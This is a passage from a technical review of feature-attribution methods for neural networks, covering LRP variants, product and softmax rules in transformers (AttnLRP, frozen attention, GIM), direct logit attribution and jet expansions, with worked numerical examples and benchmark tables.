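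Binder and colleagues accept that a good attribution should depend on the model's parameters, but they object to using this test to rank methods. Sarpong and Commey likewise call such checks necessary but not sufficient. These objections are weaker against the random-class test, which does not change the trained weights. A map that looks the same for a Persian cat and a spaniel may still show where the evidence the network used is located, but it cannot explain why the network scored one class higher than the other.

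### Splitting the network into two increasing parts

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, separate positive from negative effects in the network itself instead of in the backward rule. They rewrite a trained ReLU network f as g − h, where both g and h are convex and monotone, meaning that raising any of their inputs never lowers their output. The method relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

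Each weight matrix is split into W = W⁺ − W⁻, with no negative entries in either part, and every activation into a positive and a negative stream. A negative weight moves a signal from one stream to the other. The next sums are

z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻ and z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻,

and the new activations are max(z⁺, z⁻) and z⁻. For the neuron that adds 3 and −2, the sums are 3 and 2, so the streams carry 3 and 2 and their difference is 1. For inputs of 2 and −3, both streams carry 3. The output is 0, but the streams still record that the neuron received input.

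Without subtraction inside the streams, the numbers grow rapidly with depth. Adding the same constant to both streams leaves their difference unchanged, so Zimmermann and Loho shift or rescale the streams during the forward pass. They also subtract part of the slopes during the backward pass. A setting between 0 and 0.5 controls how much they subtract, where 0 gives the true slopes of the split network and 0.5 gives multiples of the ordinary gradient.

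On VGG-16, SplitCAM placed its highest value on the object in 93.8% of images, compared with 88.7% for guided backpropagation, the best baseline. On ResNet-18 its lead was negligible, at 97.2% to 97.1%. The results depend heavily on the amount subtracted. In one layer of VGG-16, a simpler gradient version scored 89.8% at a setting of 0.5, 95.6% at 0.35 and 40.1% at 0, which is below the 45.8% scored by a random map. The improvement therefore comes from a compromise between the two kinds of slope, not from the exact split alone.

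The identity holds only for ReLU. For Swish, Zimmermann and Loho suggest substituting a small ReLU network first, which makes the split exact for the substitute but not for the original. For transformers, they propose expanding products:

(a⁺ − a⁻)(b⁺ − b⁻) = (a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻) − (a⁺b⁻ + a⁻b⁺).

Both brackets contain only positive terms, so gates and attention products can also be split. The paper proves that networks built from sums, maxima and products have such a decomposition, but leaves the transformer versions of its attribution methods to future work. Softmax also uses exponentials and division, which the paper's construction does not include.

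### Attribution as a game played backward

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and the alpha-beta rule as outcomes of two-player games that start at the output and move towards the inputs. It builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's proof that a ReLU network's output is the value of such a game.

In the Stopping Game, a player at a neuron can stop, for a payoff of zero, or continue to a random input, chosen with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The payoff at a network input is that input's value, and each move multiplies the payoff by the neuron's total absolute weight. For the neuron that adds 3 and −2, with weights 1 and −1, the expected payoff of continuing is 2 × (½ · 3 − ½ · 2) = 1, so the player continues. If the neuron adds 2 and −3 instead, that payoff is −1, so the player stops. The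 best choice gives max(0, z). An input's slope is the frequency of visits to it on the player's own turns minus the frequency on the opponent's turns, both weighted by the payoff multipliers. In the first example, the weighted frequency is 2 × ½ = 1 for each input, so the slopes are 1 and −1.

In the Routing Game, the players choose the next neuron themselves and earn a bonus for spreading their choices, equal to the entropy of the choice probabilities times a temperature τ. Because the payoffs are logarithms of contributions, the best probabilities are proportional to the contributions raised to the power 1/τ. Supporting contributions of 3 and 1 get probabilities of 75% and 25% at τ = 1, as in LRP, and 90% and 10% at τ = 0.5. With separate routes for positive and negative weights, τ = 1 reproduces the whole alpha-beta family in ReLU networks.

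An entropy bonus on the choice to stop or continue turns ReLU into softplus, which some researchers use to steady explanations. If the player continues with probability p, the best expected payoff is

max over p of [p · z − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] = ln(1 + exp(z)).

The best p is the sigmoid of z, which is also the slope of softplus, so the visits now give the gradient of a softplus network. At z = 1, the player continues with probability 0.731 and the value is 1.313. The remaining 0.582 is the entropy bonus, which is exactly the part of the output that gradient times input does not assign, so the inputs' credits still do not add up to the output.

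The paper tested its rules on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with 565 images with object masks. The tuned version lowers τ to 0.4 and reduces the weight of tokens whose attention scores are sensitive to noise. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

| Method | Attribution inside the object (higher is better) | Score left after removing top pixels (lower is better) | Largest change under small noise (lower is better) |
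|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned Routing Game | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

The tuned version located objects best, but its map predicted the effect of removing pixels less well and was less stable. It located objects better because it departs from the exact alpha-beta rule, which did worse at this than the other LRP methods. After all the weights were randomised, the alpha-beta map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of any method on this model. The exact results hold for ReLU networks, and for transformers only when attention weights, normalisation statistics and GELU gates are held constant.

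### Reporting both sides of a conflict

In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023), Dejl, Zhang and colleagues give each input two scores, one for its positive effects and one for its negative effects. Their example is a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ indicates chest pain and x₂ indicates that the pain worsens with breathing. If both inputs are 1, the output and its gradient are 0, which suggests that neither symptom mattered. They estimate that 49% of neurons in the fully connected networks they studied have conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.

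CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) carries separate positive and negative totals forward through the network. At each activation function, it measures the effect of the combined total and the effects the two totals would have had without cancelling. A constant c between 0 and 1 sets how much of the cancelled effects to include. In the heart-attack example, c = 1 gives 0.9 to chest pain and −0.9 to the other symptom, while c = 0 gives zero to both.

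CAFE also works with activations that are not monotone. Dejl and colleagues give the example of a GELU neuron whose positive inputs total 0.5 and whose negative inputs total −1.5. Their sum of −1 lowers the output by 0.16. Without the negative inputs, the positive ones would have raised it by 0.35. Removing the positive inputs would also raise the output, by 0.06, because GELU increases again as z falls below the point where GELU is lowest. CAFE records this as a positive effect of the negative inputs, which a rule based on signs alone would not capture.

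The scores satisfy completeness for any c if they include the biases. Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE never hides or understates a conflict within a neuron, but their proof covers only ReLU networks with c = 1 and a baseline of zero. On seven tabular datasets, they measured each method's error in predicting the effect of changing the inputs. For small changes on a dataset of home-equity loans, the error was 11.89 for CAFE with c = 0.5, 12.39 for sampled Shapley values and 14.52 for gradient times input. On a forest-cover dataset, Shapley values had a lower error than CAFE (577.8 versus 605.5), but they took more than ten times as long to compute on average.

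## Products and softmax: gated layers and attention

The rules so far apply to neurons that combine their inputs into one sum before applying the nonlinearity. That sum receives all the credit, and the rules only have to divide that credit among its terms. Transformers also contain operations in which several signals interact, such as the products in SwiGLU layers and attention heads. The ratio f(z)/z does not determine how to divide credit between two factors. For softmax, this ratio can be infinite, because softmax turns an entry of zero into a positive weight.

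### Why a product counts twice

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, 3 and −2, so the output is −6. The derivative with respect to each input is the value of the other, so gradient times input attributes −6 to each input. The attributions sum to −12, twice the output.

Mehri and colleagues prove that this happens with any product of two complete factors. Let f(x) = g(x) · h(x), and suppose that gradient times input adds up to g(x) for the first factor and to h(x) for the second. By the product rule,

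Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = h(x) · Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ + g(x) · Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂h/∂xᵢ = 2 · g(x) · h(x).

If the factors have biases, the same calculation works once the sums include the bias terms. Without biases, scaling leads to the same result. Doubling x doubles both factors and quadruples their product, so by Euler's theorem, gradient times input sums to twice the output.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) shows the same error in an attention score, which multiplies a query by a key. With an input x = 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the score is 12 × 15 = 180, but gradient times input gives 360. The product rule adds the effect of changing the query with the key held constant to the effect of changing the key with the query held constant. Because x changes both at once, this sum counts the change twice.

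### The half rule

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derive a correction from Shapley values. With a baseline of zero, a product stays at zero until its last factor is set to its actual value, so that factor receives the whole product. Each of N factors comes last in 1/N of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/N of the product. For two factors this is the half rule, under which the inputs 3 and −2 each receive −3.

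A Taylor expansion leads to the same rule. Each of the N first-order terms equals the full product f, so the constant term must be −(N − 1) · f for the expansion to sum to f. Dividing this constant equally among the factors leaves each with f/N. In code, the rule only requires multiplying the gradient by one half wherever it passes back through a product of two factors.

The equal split depends on the zero baseline. If the first factor has a baseline of 1 instead, the Shapley values for 3 and −2 are −2 and −4. Completeness also allows unequal shares. Mehri and colleagues prove that if both factors are complete, any weights a and b with a + b = 1 restore the exact sum. Setting a = 0 freezes one factor and gives all the credit to the other. Only the credited factor then needs to be complete, which is useful when the frozen factor is a softmax.

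Another weakness of the half rule is that it violates implementation invariance, as LRP already did for ReLU networks. Its attributions for a product of three factors depend on how the network groups them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. An equal three-way split would give each factor 8.

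You et al. tested whether this matters in a trained model. They trained an attention layer without softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Such a layer can multiply the queries and keys first, or the keys and values first. The two versions shared their weights and computed the same function, but their attributions had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention applies softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping.

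### Gated feed-forward layers

A unit in a SwiGLU layer computes SiLU(u) · v, where u and v are different linear functions of the layer's input. The ratio rule makes the SiLU branch complete. If the linear branch has no bias, it is complete too, and the half rule then gives an exact total.

For example, let u be the sum of 3 and −2, which is 1, and let v be the second input with its sign reversed, which is 2. The branches return 0.731 and 2, and the unit returns their product, 1.462.

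| Treatment | Credit to 3 | Credit to −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5.566 | −2.249 | 3.317 |
| Ratio rule for SiLU, product unscaled | 4.386 | −1.462 | 2.924 |
| Ratio rule for SiLU, half rule for the product | 2.193 | −0.731 | 1.462 |
| SiLU branch frozen | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| Shapley values of the inputs | 0.969 | 0.493 | 1.462 |

The last three rows are exact, but they differ even in the sign of the second input's credit. Freezing the SiLU branch gives the input 3 no credit, although removing that input would lower the output by 1.939. The half rule gives the input −2 negative credit, although removing it would reduce the output to zero. Equal shares are the Shapley values of the two branches, not of the inputs that feed them.

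Edin and colleagues describe a related limitation. Dividing by two is appropriate when a signal affects both factors equally, but the layer's input is a sum of many components' outputs, and a component may affect mainly one factor. They still found that the correction helped in most of their tests.

### Freezing the attention weights

An attention head returns a weighted sum of values, y = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ. Softmax computes the weights pᵢ from the attention scores, or logits. If two tokens have logits 2 and 0 and values 1 and −1, their weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. This equals tanh(1), because with these values a two-token head computes the tanh of half the difference between its logits.

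Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how far gradient times input departs from conservation in an attention head. Let xᵢ be the vectors that the head reads, x′ⱼ the vectors that supply the queries, yⱼ the head's outputs and R the relevance of each vector. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 · Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

Covⱼ(q, x) is the attention-weighted covariance between the logits and the vectors for output j. The proposition assumes that the logits and the vectors both have a weighted average of zero, but the equation holds without this assumption because each of the two extra terms in the general derivation equals Covⱼ(q, x).

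The doubling result explains the factor of 2. A logit is the product of a query and a key, and each receives credit for the logit's whole effect. In the two-token head, the covariance is 0.420, and gradient times input distributes 0.762 + 2 × 0.420 = 1.602 instead of 0.762. Ali and colleagues expect a nonzero covariance in practice, because the logits are computed from the same vectors that the head averages.

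Their remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head is then a linear layer with weights pᵢⱼ, and the basic LRP rule gives

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ).

The queries and keys receive no attribution. To implement this, it is enough to detach the attention weights, which stops gradients from flowing through them, and then compute gradient times input. Mehri and colleagues use the same rule for attention because softmax is not complete. Ali and colleagues also freeze the divisor in layer normalisation, which the next section covers.

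With frozen weights, the value 1 receives 0.881 and the value −1 receives −0.119. These attributions sum exactly to the output, 0.762, and all the credit goes to the values. Yet if the logits were equal, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 0. The whole 0.762 therefore depends on the difference between the logits, which determines how much weight each token gets but receives no credit.

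### A Taylor rule for softmax

AttnLRP sends part of the credit back through the attention weights. For each product pᵢvᵢ, it applies the half rule, so the weight and the value receive equal shares. It then replaces softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion at the observed logits. If logit i has value zᵢ, and its attention weight pᵢ has relevance Rᵢ, the logit receives

zᵢ · (Rᵢ − pᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ).

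The formula follows from the derivatives of softmax. Raising a logit zᵢ changes its own weight pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other weight pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying each weight's rate by zᵢ and by Rⱼ/pⱼ, then summing over all j, including i, gives the expression above. The logit's credit then passes through the product of query and key, where the half rule applies again.

The logits receive only part of the relevance of the weights. A bias term absorbs the rest, as it does with the tangent lines that Srinivas and Fleuret use for smooth activations. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that when all N logits are zero, softmax still returns 1/N for each, an output that no logit can account for.

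For the two-token head, the results are as follows (rounded to three places).

| Part of the head | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Value −1 | −0.119 | −0.060 |
| Logit 2 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Logit 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias term of softmax | 0 | 0.171 |

The bias term of 0.171 comes entirely from the curvature of softmax, which a first-order expansion misses. The justification for the term does not explain its size here, because with equal weights of 0.5 the values 1 and −1 cancel and the head's default output is 0. The error grows as the attention weights become more unequal. With logits of 10 and 0, the decomposition assigns less than 0.001 to the logits in total and almost half of the output to the bias term.

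Achtibat and colleagues considered assigning all the relevance to the logits, either by dividing the bias term equally among them or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its logit. Both options can assign relevance to a logit of zero. The next step backward then divides that relevance by the logit, just as the ratio rule divides by a tiny sum in a sigmoid neuron. In an example from LLaMA 2, the credits reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵ under both options, while those from AttnLRP and frozen attention stayed between −4 and 4.

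### Adding a constant to the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. The attention weights and the output stay the same, but AttnLRP's credits change because its formula multiplies by the logit itself.

| Logits | Output | Credit to first logit | Credit to second logit | Total |
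|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.762 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.762 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.210 |
| 0 and −2 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.762 | 1.260 | −1.050 | 0.210 |

The brackets in the formula sum to zero over all logits, so the constant c adds nothing to the total. But the split between the logits is arbitrary. For the same head, the difference in attention between two tokens can be attributed to the token that gets more attention, the token that gets less, or both equally.

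How a constant shift in the logits affects the input attributions depends on where the shift comes from. Adding the same bias vector to every key shifts all the logits for a given query by the same amount, but the tokens' credits don't change if the bias keeps its own share of the credit. If the shift comes from a component that all the token vectors share, that component receives credits of different signs at different tokens, although it has no effect on the attention weights.

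Frozen attention avoids the problem because it never assigns credit to the logits.

### Evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on vision and language models. For the vision transformer ViT-B-16 and LLaMA 2, they used the same kind of removal test as the MambaLRP study and scored the area between two output curves. For Mixtral, which answered questions about a passage, they measured how often the token with the most relevance was inside the correct answer. Higher scores are better in every column.

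| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Frozen attention | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Frozen attention with gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP scored highest on all four tasks, but the softmax rule does not explain the whole difference. On ViT-B-16, AttnLRP also used the gamma rule in linear layers. When frozen attention used the gamma rule too, its score was within 0.13 of AttnLRP's. Achtibat and colleagues recommend freezing softmax in standard vision transformers when speed matters.

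In the language models, part of the gain came from other gates. Mixtral and LLaMA 2 have gated feed-forward layers, and Mixtral also uses softmax to weight the outputs of several specialised feed-forward networks, called experts. The frozen method treated all of these gates as constants. Achtibat and colleagues replaced its rules one type of layer at a time:

- For LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia, the new attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the half rule in the gated layers raised it to 10.93.
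- For Mixtral, the attention rules raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, the half rule in the gated layers raised it to 0.78, and the softmax rule for the experts raised it to 0.96.
- Flan-T5, which has neither kind of extra gate, improved only from 0.90 to 0.94.

The attention rules helped on their own, but they account for only about half of the gain on Wikipedia and less than half on Mixtral.

### Evidence for frozen attention

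You et al. tested how well attributions match the effect of removing one token at a time. They used BERT, which has ordinary feed-forward layers, on two sets of film reviews: single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They blocked attention to each token in turn, measured the change in the output, and correlated these leave-one-out effects with the attributions. They also ran a deletion test like the one above, again scoring the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

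| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effects | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |

Frozen attention matched the leave-one-out effects much better on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. In the deletion test, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and frozen attention did slightly better on IMDB.

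You et al. also froze the attention weights in only some of BERT's 12 layers and used AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, freezing the first six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, while freezing the last six raised it to 0.55. Layer 10 had the largest effect of any single layer. They conclude that propagating credit through softmax does the most harm in the middle and late layers.

The IMDB results support this less clearly. Freezing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but freezing only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

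You et al. propose two explanations for the errors they attribute to softmax. The first is that softmax returns equal weights when all logits are equal, and LRP then spreads relevance over inputs that provided no evidence. This objection does not fit AttnLRP well when the logits are near zero, because AttnLRP's formula multiplies by the logit and so assigns almost no relevance. The second is that a first-order expansion describes only small changes, while removing a token can change the attention weights substantially. In the two-token head, for example, the bias term absorbs more of the output as the gap between the logits grows.

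### Gradients that softmax hides

Edin and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the same derivative. They want to recover the influence of the logits instead of blocking it. Let gₖ be the slope of the model's output with respect to attention weight pₖ. The slope with respect to logit j is then

pⱼ · Σₖ pₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ), where k runs over the other tokens.

The slope can be small for two reasons. If softmax is saturated, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so every product pⱼpₖ is tiny. With logits of 10 and 0, that product is 0.000045. If several tokens have large weights but similar values, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are small instead. Edin and colleagues focus on this second case, which they call attention self-repair.

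Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 4 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. Masking either of the first two tokens lowers the output by only 0.009, because softmax shifts the lost weight to the other one. Masking both lowers it to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at once. It would be wrong to call both soldiers innocent just because stopping only one of them would not save the prisoner.

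They prove that the slope is small whenever all tokens with substantial weight have the same g. If each remaining token has weight at most ε, the slope is at most ε · pⱼ times the sum of |gⱼ − gₖ| over those remaining tokens. In language models, they find an average of 65 to 1,200 cases of self-repair per input, depending on the model and dataset.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) recomputes softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 makes the weights more equal, so tokens with small weights and different values have more influence on the slope. In the three-token example, the product p₁p₃, which controls the slope of the first logit, rises from 0.0045 to 0.030. GIM also applies the half rule to products and freezes the divisor in layer normalisation.

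The temperature change aims to approximate the effect of changing several logits together, not to produce an exact sum. Plots for LLaMA-3.2 1B show that it approximates the effect of removing the two largest logits together more closely than the ordinary gradient does. But it contributes less to GIM's overall performance than the other two changes. One of the tests measured how much a prediction suffers when the tokens with the highest attributions are removed. Averaging the scores for LLaMA-3.2 1B over six datasets gives:

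| Method | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| GIM | 0.68 |
| GIM without the temperature change | 0.65 |
| GIM without the half rule | 0.52 |
| GIM without frozen layer normalisation | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 |

For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the temperature change improved the score on most of the datasets. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature of 2 using a different model, Gemma-2 2B. They call the method a naive solution to self-repair.

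GIM did better at finding the connections inside a model that matter for a task, averaging 2.13 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results for every task. A method that learns which components to keep, from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), has since outscored both GIM and AttnLRP on this benchmark.

### Why the results disagree

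The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. A leave-one-out test removes a single token, while a deletion test removes more and more tokens. In the table from You and colleagues, the true leave-one-out effects score below AttnLRP in both deletion tests. A method can therefore predict the effects of single removals poorly and still rank tokens well for deletion.

Self-repair is one reason the two tests can diverge. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either has little effect, but a deletion test eventually removes both. This may also help explain the low correlations on IMDB, where longer reviews probably repeat more information. However, it does not explain why frozen attention matches single removals better on SST. In the head with three tokens, frozen attention gives each of the first two tokens 0.495, far more than the 0.009 that removing either one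 takes away.

The way the tests remove a token may matter more. You et al. block attention to the token, so softmax redistributes its weight. In their language model tests, Achtibat et al. replace the token's embedding with zeros, so the token can still receive attention. These operations have different effects in the two-token head if a zero embedding gives a logit and a value of zero.

| Measure | First token | Second token | Ratio of sizes |
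|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of blocking attention | 1.762 | −0.238 | 7.4 |
| Credit from frozen attention | 0.881 | −0.119 | 7.4 |
| Effect of a zero embedding | 1.262 | −0.119 | 10.6 |
| Credit from AttnLRP, without the query's share | 0.545 | −0.060 | 9.2 |

Frozen attention's attributions are exactly proportional to the effects of the first kind of removal, while AttnLRP's are closer to the effects of the second. This example shows that the choice of removal can favour one rule over the other, though the exact match is specific to it.

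The models also differ. AttnLRP had its largest leads on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, where the frozen method also ignored the gates in feed-forward layers. Its lead was small on Flan-T5 and ViT-B-16, which, like BERT, have no such gates. A fairer comparison of the softmax rules would treat every other layer the same way and run both kinds of removal on the same models.

Edin and colleagues argue that an attribution should estimate the joint effect of several interacting logits if a change to the input would affect them together, and their individual effects otherwise. It is hard to know which case applies in a deep network, because the number of paths from an early layer to a later logit grows exponentially with depth. In an earlier version of their paper, You and colleagues suggest deriving one rule for a whole attention block instead of separate rules for its products and its softmax. This rule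 would not depend on how the block groups its products, and it could reduce the error that comes from linearising softmax separately.

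## Residual connections and normalisation layers

Every attribution rule for activation functions, products and softmax holds something fixed, averages over a path or leaves a remainder. A transformer's final state is a sum, so it can be split into its terms without any of these.

### An exact sum for any activation

If e is a token's embedding and oₗ is the vector that layer l adds, the residual stream ends as

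h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L.

To predict the next token, the network normalises h and takes its dot product with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's score, or output logit. Before normalisation, the score of a token with vector w is

w · h = w · e + w · o₁ + w · o₂ + … + w · o_L,

with one term for the embedding and one for each layer.

These terms can be split further. An attention layer normally joins its heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same output as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products. A feed-forward layer adds up each neuron's output weights multiplied by its activation. Any biases are separate terms.

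Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. A related tool, the logit lens, applies the final step to the running sum after each layer to see how the prediction develops. Elhage and colleagues argue that it is better to study the separate terms, because the stream is only their sum.

The split is exact for any activation function, because each layer applies the function before adding its output to the stream. Suppose the stream is a single number, the embedding is 3, and layer 1 adds −2. Layer 2 then applies f to the sum, which is 1, and adds f(1). With w = 1, the score is 3 − 2 + f(1).

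| Nonlinearity | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Score | Score minus the score without layer 1's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| GELU | 3 | −2 | 0.841 | 1.841 | −4.155 |
| SiLU | 3 | −2 | 0.731 | 1.731 | −4.127 |
| tanh | 3 | −2 | 0.762 | 1.762 | −2.233 |
| sigmoid | 3 | −2 | 0.731 | 1.731 | −2.222 |
| softplus | 3 | −2 | 1.313 | 2.313 | −3.735 |

The three terms add up to the score in every row, even for sigmoid and softplus. But the last column differs from layer 1's term of −2, because removing layer 1's output also changes what layer 2 receives. Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds to the final state, not its influence on later components.

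Direct logit attribution can hide an essential part of a mechanism. In a two-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found second-layer heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They find the right place only because a first-layer head has already written information about each token's predecessor into the residual stream. Direct logit attribution credits the induction head with the copied token but gives the first-layer head no credit for making the copying possible.

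### From layers to paths

To credit earlier components for layer 2's output, we would have to split f(3 − 2) into a part due to 3 and a part due to −2. That is easy if the layers are linear. If layer 1 multiplies the stream by A₁ and layer 2 multiplies it by A₂, the final state is

(1 + A₂)(1 + A₁)x = x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x.

Each term corresponds to a path from input to output that passes through some layers and skips the rest. With x = 3, A₁ = −2/3 and A₂ = 1/2, the paths contribute 3, −2, 1.5 and −1, which add up to 1.5. A network with L such layers has 2ᴸ paths, or about 17 million for 24 layers.

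With GELU in layer 2, applying the layer to each term separately gives 2.996 for 3 and −0.046 for −2. These sum to 2.950, but the layer's actual output is 0.841.

Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by studying models without feed-forward layers, ignoring layer normalisation, and freezing the attention weights. The output logits are then a linear function of the tokens. In a two-layer model, each path runs from the embedding to the logits directly, through a single head, or through one head in each layer.

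"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures how much paths through more than one attention head matter by running the model several times with its attention weights fixed at previously recorded values. The first run saves each head's output but adds zero to the residual stream in its place. Each later run adds the outputs saved in the run before, which allows paths through one more head, and the change in prediction error shows what those paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little. The test could not detect the first-layer head's help to the induction heads, because that help changes the attention weights, which the test holds fixed.

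*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces credit through the attention weights with a method called UNPACK, which starts from each component's direct contribution and works backward to the embeddings. A neuron's pre-activation sum is linear in the residual stream, and so is an attention score if the query stays fixed. Each earlier component therefore has a definite share of the sum or score, and UNPACK divides the credit in proportion to these shares.

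In a test of UNPACK on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the correct next word ("Alice" here) received the most credit in 97% of prompts. The first mention of the repeated name ("Bob") kept strong credit, while the second lost it. This fits earlier findings that the model uses the second mention to detect the repetition and suppress that name. The pattern did not appear in control prompts with three different names.

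### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extend the path expansion to nonlinear layers. A jet is a Taylor expansion cut off at a chosen order and treated as a function. For a layer f that reads the sum x₁ + x₂, the first-order version is

f(x₁ + x₂) = w₁ · [f(x₁) + f′(x₁) · x₂] + w₂ · [f(x₂) + f′(x₂) · x₁] + remainder,

where w₁ and w₂ are not negative and add up to 1. Each bracket estimates the layer's output by starting at one of the two terms and following the tangent line to the actual sum. The remainder is whatever the weighted estimates miss.

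For layer 2 in the example, which reads 3 − 2, the estimates are as follows.

| Nonlinearity | Output | Estimate from 3 | Estimate from −2 | Remainder, equal weights | Smallest possible remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.841 | 0.972 | −0.301 | 0.506 | 0 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | 0.682 | −0.511 | 0.646 | 0.050 |
| tanh | 0.762 | 0.975 | −0.752 | 0.650 | 0 |

The remainder depends heavily on the weights. With GELU, it is zero if the estimate from 3 has a weight of 0.897. With SiLU, no choice of weights makes it zero, because both estimates are below the true output.

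For ReLU, exact weights exist for almost every input. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows that first-order expansions can be exact for any residual network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. However, the weights have to change with the input. If the terms have opposite signs and a positive sum, all the weight goes to the positive term, so the weights act much like a gate set according to the input.

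Applying the expansion at every layer, and then to the final normalisation, produces 2ᴸ paths and a remainder. Adding higher-order terms does not always shrink this remainder. For example, the Taylor series of tanh around −2 converges only within a distance of about 2.54. The actual sum is 3 away from −2, so adding terms eventually makes the estimate worse.

The paths are also not fully separate, because the estimate from 3, f(3) − 2f′(3), depends on the −2 as well. An order-zero expansion avoids this by using only f(3) and f(−2), but it is not exact even for ReLU. For example, ReLU returns 5 when the terms are 3 and 2, but a weighted average of 3 and 2 cannot exceed 3.

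Chen, Xu and colleagues compared the expansions with the real output logits of several GPT models on 100 sentences. After they optimised the weights, the average cosine similarity was close to 1. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the logits, and a close match in the total does not show that the individual paths are meaningful. To test some of the paths, the researchers removed attention heads from the first layer of the language model OLMo-7B. They had inferred a role for each head from its paths, such as completing phrases like "for use purposes". The relevant logit fell in all four reported cases, but by only 0.157 for one head and less than 0.01 for the other three. The researchers suggest that other components can perform the same roles, and that they had examined only some of the paths.

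The method rewrites the network as paths plus a remainder, and is not presented as an approximation in any strict sense. The rewriting is not unique, so the user has to choose the order and the weights.

### Large terms that cancel at a skip connection

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats a residual connection, or skip connection, as a neuron with two inputs, the stream's value u and the layer's output v. As in any neuron, the basic rule multiplies the relevance by large factors when u and v nearly cancel.

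Chefer and colleagues illustrate this with u = eᵃ and v = 1 − eᵃ, which always sum to 1. With a = 5 and a relevance of 1, the credits are 148.4 and −147.4. These still sum to 1, so conservation does not prevent the problem.

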